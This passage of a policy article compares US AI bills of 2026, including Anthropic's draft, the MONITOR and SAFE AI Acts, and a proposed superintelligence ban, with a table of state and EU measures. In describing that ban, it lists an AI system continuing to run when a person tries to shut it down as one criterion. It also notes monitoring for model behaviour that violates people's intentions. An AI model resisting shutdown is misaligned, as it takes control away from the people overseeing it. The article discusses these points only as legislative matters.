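Anthropic has an obvious interest in who can suspend a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June lasted 18 days. Anthropic's draft bill would apparently require the government to get a judge's order for such a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

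Requiring a judge's approval also protects against the political abuse that Ball fears. A government that wanted to block a useful model because it displaces jobs would struggle to show an imminent risk of 50 deaths. However, the judge would have to decide a technical dispute quickly, with the developer holding most of the evidence.

### The bills of December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and stricter bills appeared within a month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

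Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to Tegmark's plan. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Trahan has revised FRONTIER to let stricter state laws stand. The new version still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

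Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public. Sanders's proposed ban is permanent, unlike the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, so a developer could not get permission however good its evidence was.

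The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, which OpenAI says its models already have to some extent. Its other criteria include continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If a court read the criteria loosely, the ban could cover useful systems well short of what most people mean by superintelligence, as Ball predicted.

| Measure | Trigger | Who has to show what | Who can stop a model | How likely the harm must be |
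|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developer takes reasonable care; state proves a violation | Court, at the state's request | "Unreasonable risk" |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Developer publishes a safety plan and follows it | No official before release | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
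| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much as in California | Much as in California | No official before release | No figure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developer publishes a plan and undergoes independent audits | No official before release | No figure |
| EU AI Act and code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Provider justifies its own judgment that the risk is acceptable | European Commission, afterwards | Provider sets the criteria |
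| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for big spenders | Assessor weighs benefits and risks; government justifies any suspension | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent" risk, no figure |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Most advanced capabilities | Developer may have to prove reasonable steps on request | Government, subject to court challenge | No published text |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Largest developers | Developer tests and publishes; government persuades a judge | Federal judge | "Foreseeable, imminent" |
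| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Model meets government standards in government tests | Commerce Secretary | "Unacceptably dangerous", no figure |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Developer obtains approval before release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Left to the approval process |

The proposals in the bottom two rows come closest to placing the full burden on developers, but neither is law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into final legislation.

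### Approval and promises without a law

American developers may already need a form of approval in practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which Ball had described in June. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. The public therefore can't tell what a developer has to show, or whether officials treat all companies alike. A statute could at least specify what developers must show and require officials to treat them alike.

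The administration officially relies on promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Anthropic's Amodei, who has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Trump, who dismisses calls to slow down, both signed the accord. Getting them to agree was not much of an achievement, though, because nobody can enforce it.

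Anthropic dropped one such promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Schiff described this problem in October, when he argued that companies that put safety first risk falling behind. Anthropic also faces financial pressure not to pause. According to Common Dreams, it has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, and could not cancel about 80% of it. A long pause would leave it paying for computers it wasn't fully using.

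In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026). The rules would cover only the few companies at the frontier and be based on what their models can do, with common testing and independent assessments. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates people's intentions and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". This would place a burden of production on developers, but OpenAI didn't ask for a regulator that must approve each model.

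### Who accepted these rules, and who objects

Supporters of disclosure and auditing have very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe. SB 53 was supported by both Ball, whose estimate is 0.01%, and Anthropic, whose chief executive's estimate is 25%. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has backed the laws in all three states. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the probability of doom above 99%, called FRONTIER a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

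These people don't all want the same things in the end. Yampolskiy would presumably like much more than audits, and a large developer may back a mild law partly to prevent a strict one. Their support still shows that people who disagree this much about extinction can accept the same rule without settling that dispute first. New evidence has also changed some positions. In September, OpenAI endorsed several Californian bills it had previously declined to support, and Lehane attributed this to the recent jump in capabilities.

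Critics who want stricter rules say disclosure leaves the decision with the wrong people. Common Dreams argues that self-regulation is "tantamount today to no regulation". Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, a law that collects evidence now may produce less useful evidence later. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development while Congress writes better laws.

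Others fear that regulation will slow the industry. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Trump has called the demands for a slowdown "negative forces". Many companies would prefer one federal law to a different one in every state. But a weak federal law that overrides state laws could remove the few duties developers now have. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, partly because they expected the industry to use it to challenge state measures in court.

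The next Congress could pass a stricter bill without agreeing on a probability, but it would probably need Trump's signature, because Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, too few to override a veto alone. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. If it passed in March 2027, developers could release new models under current rules until September 2028.
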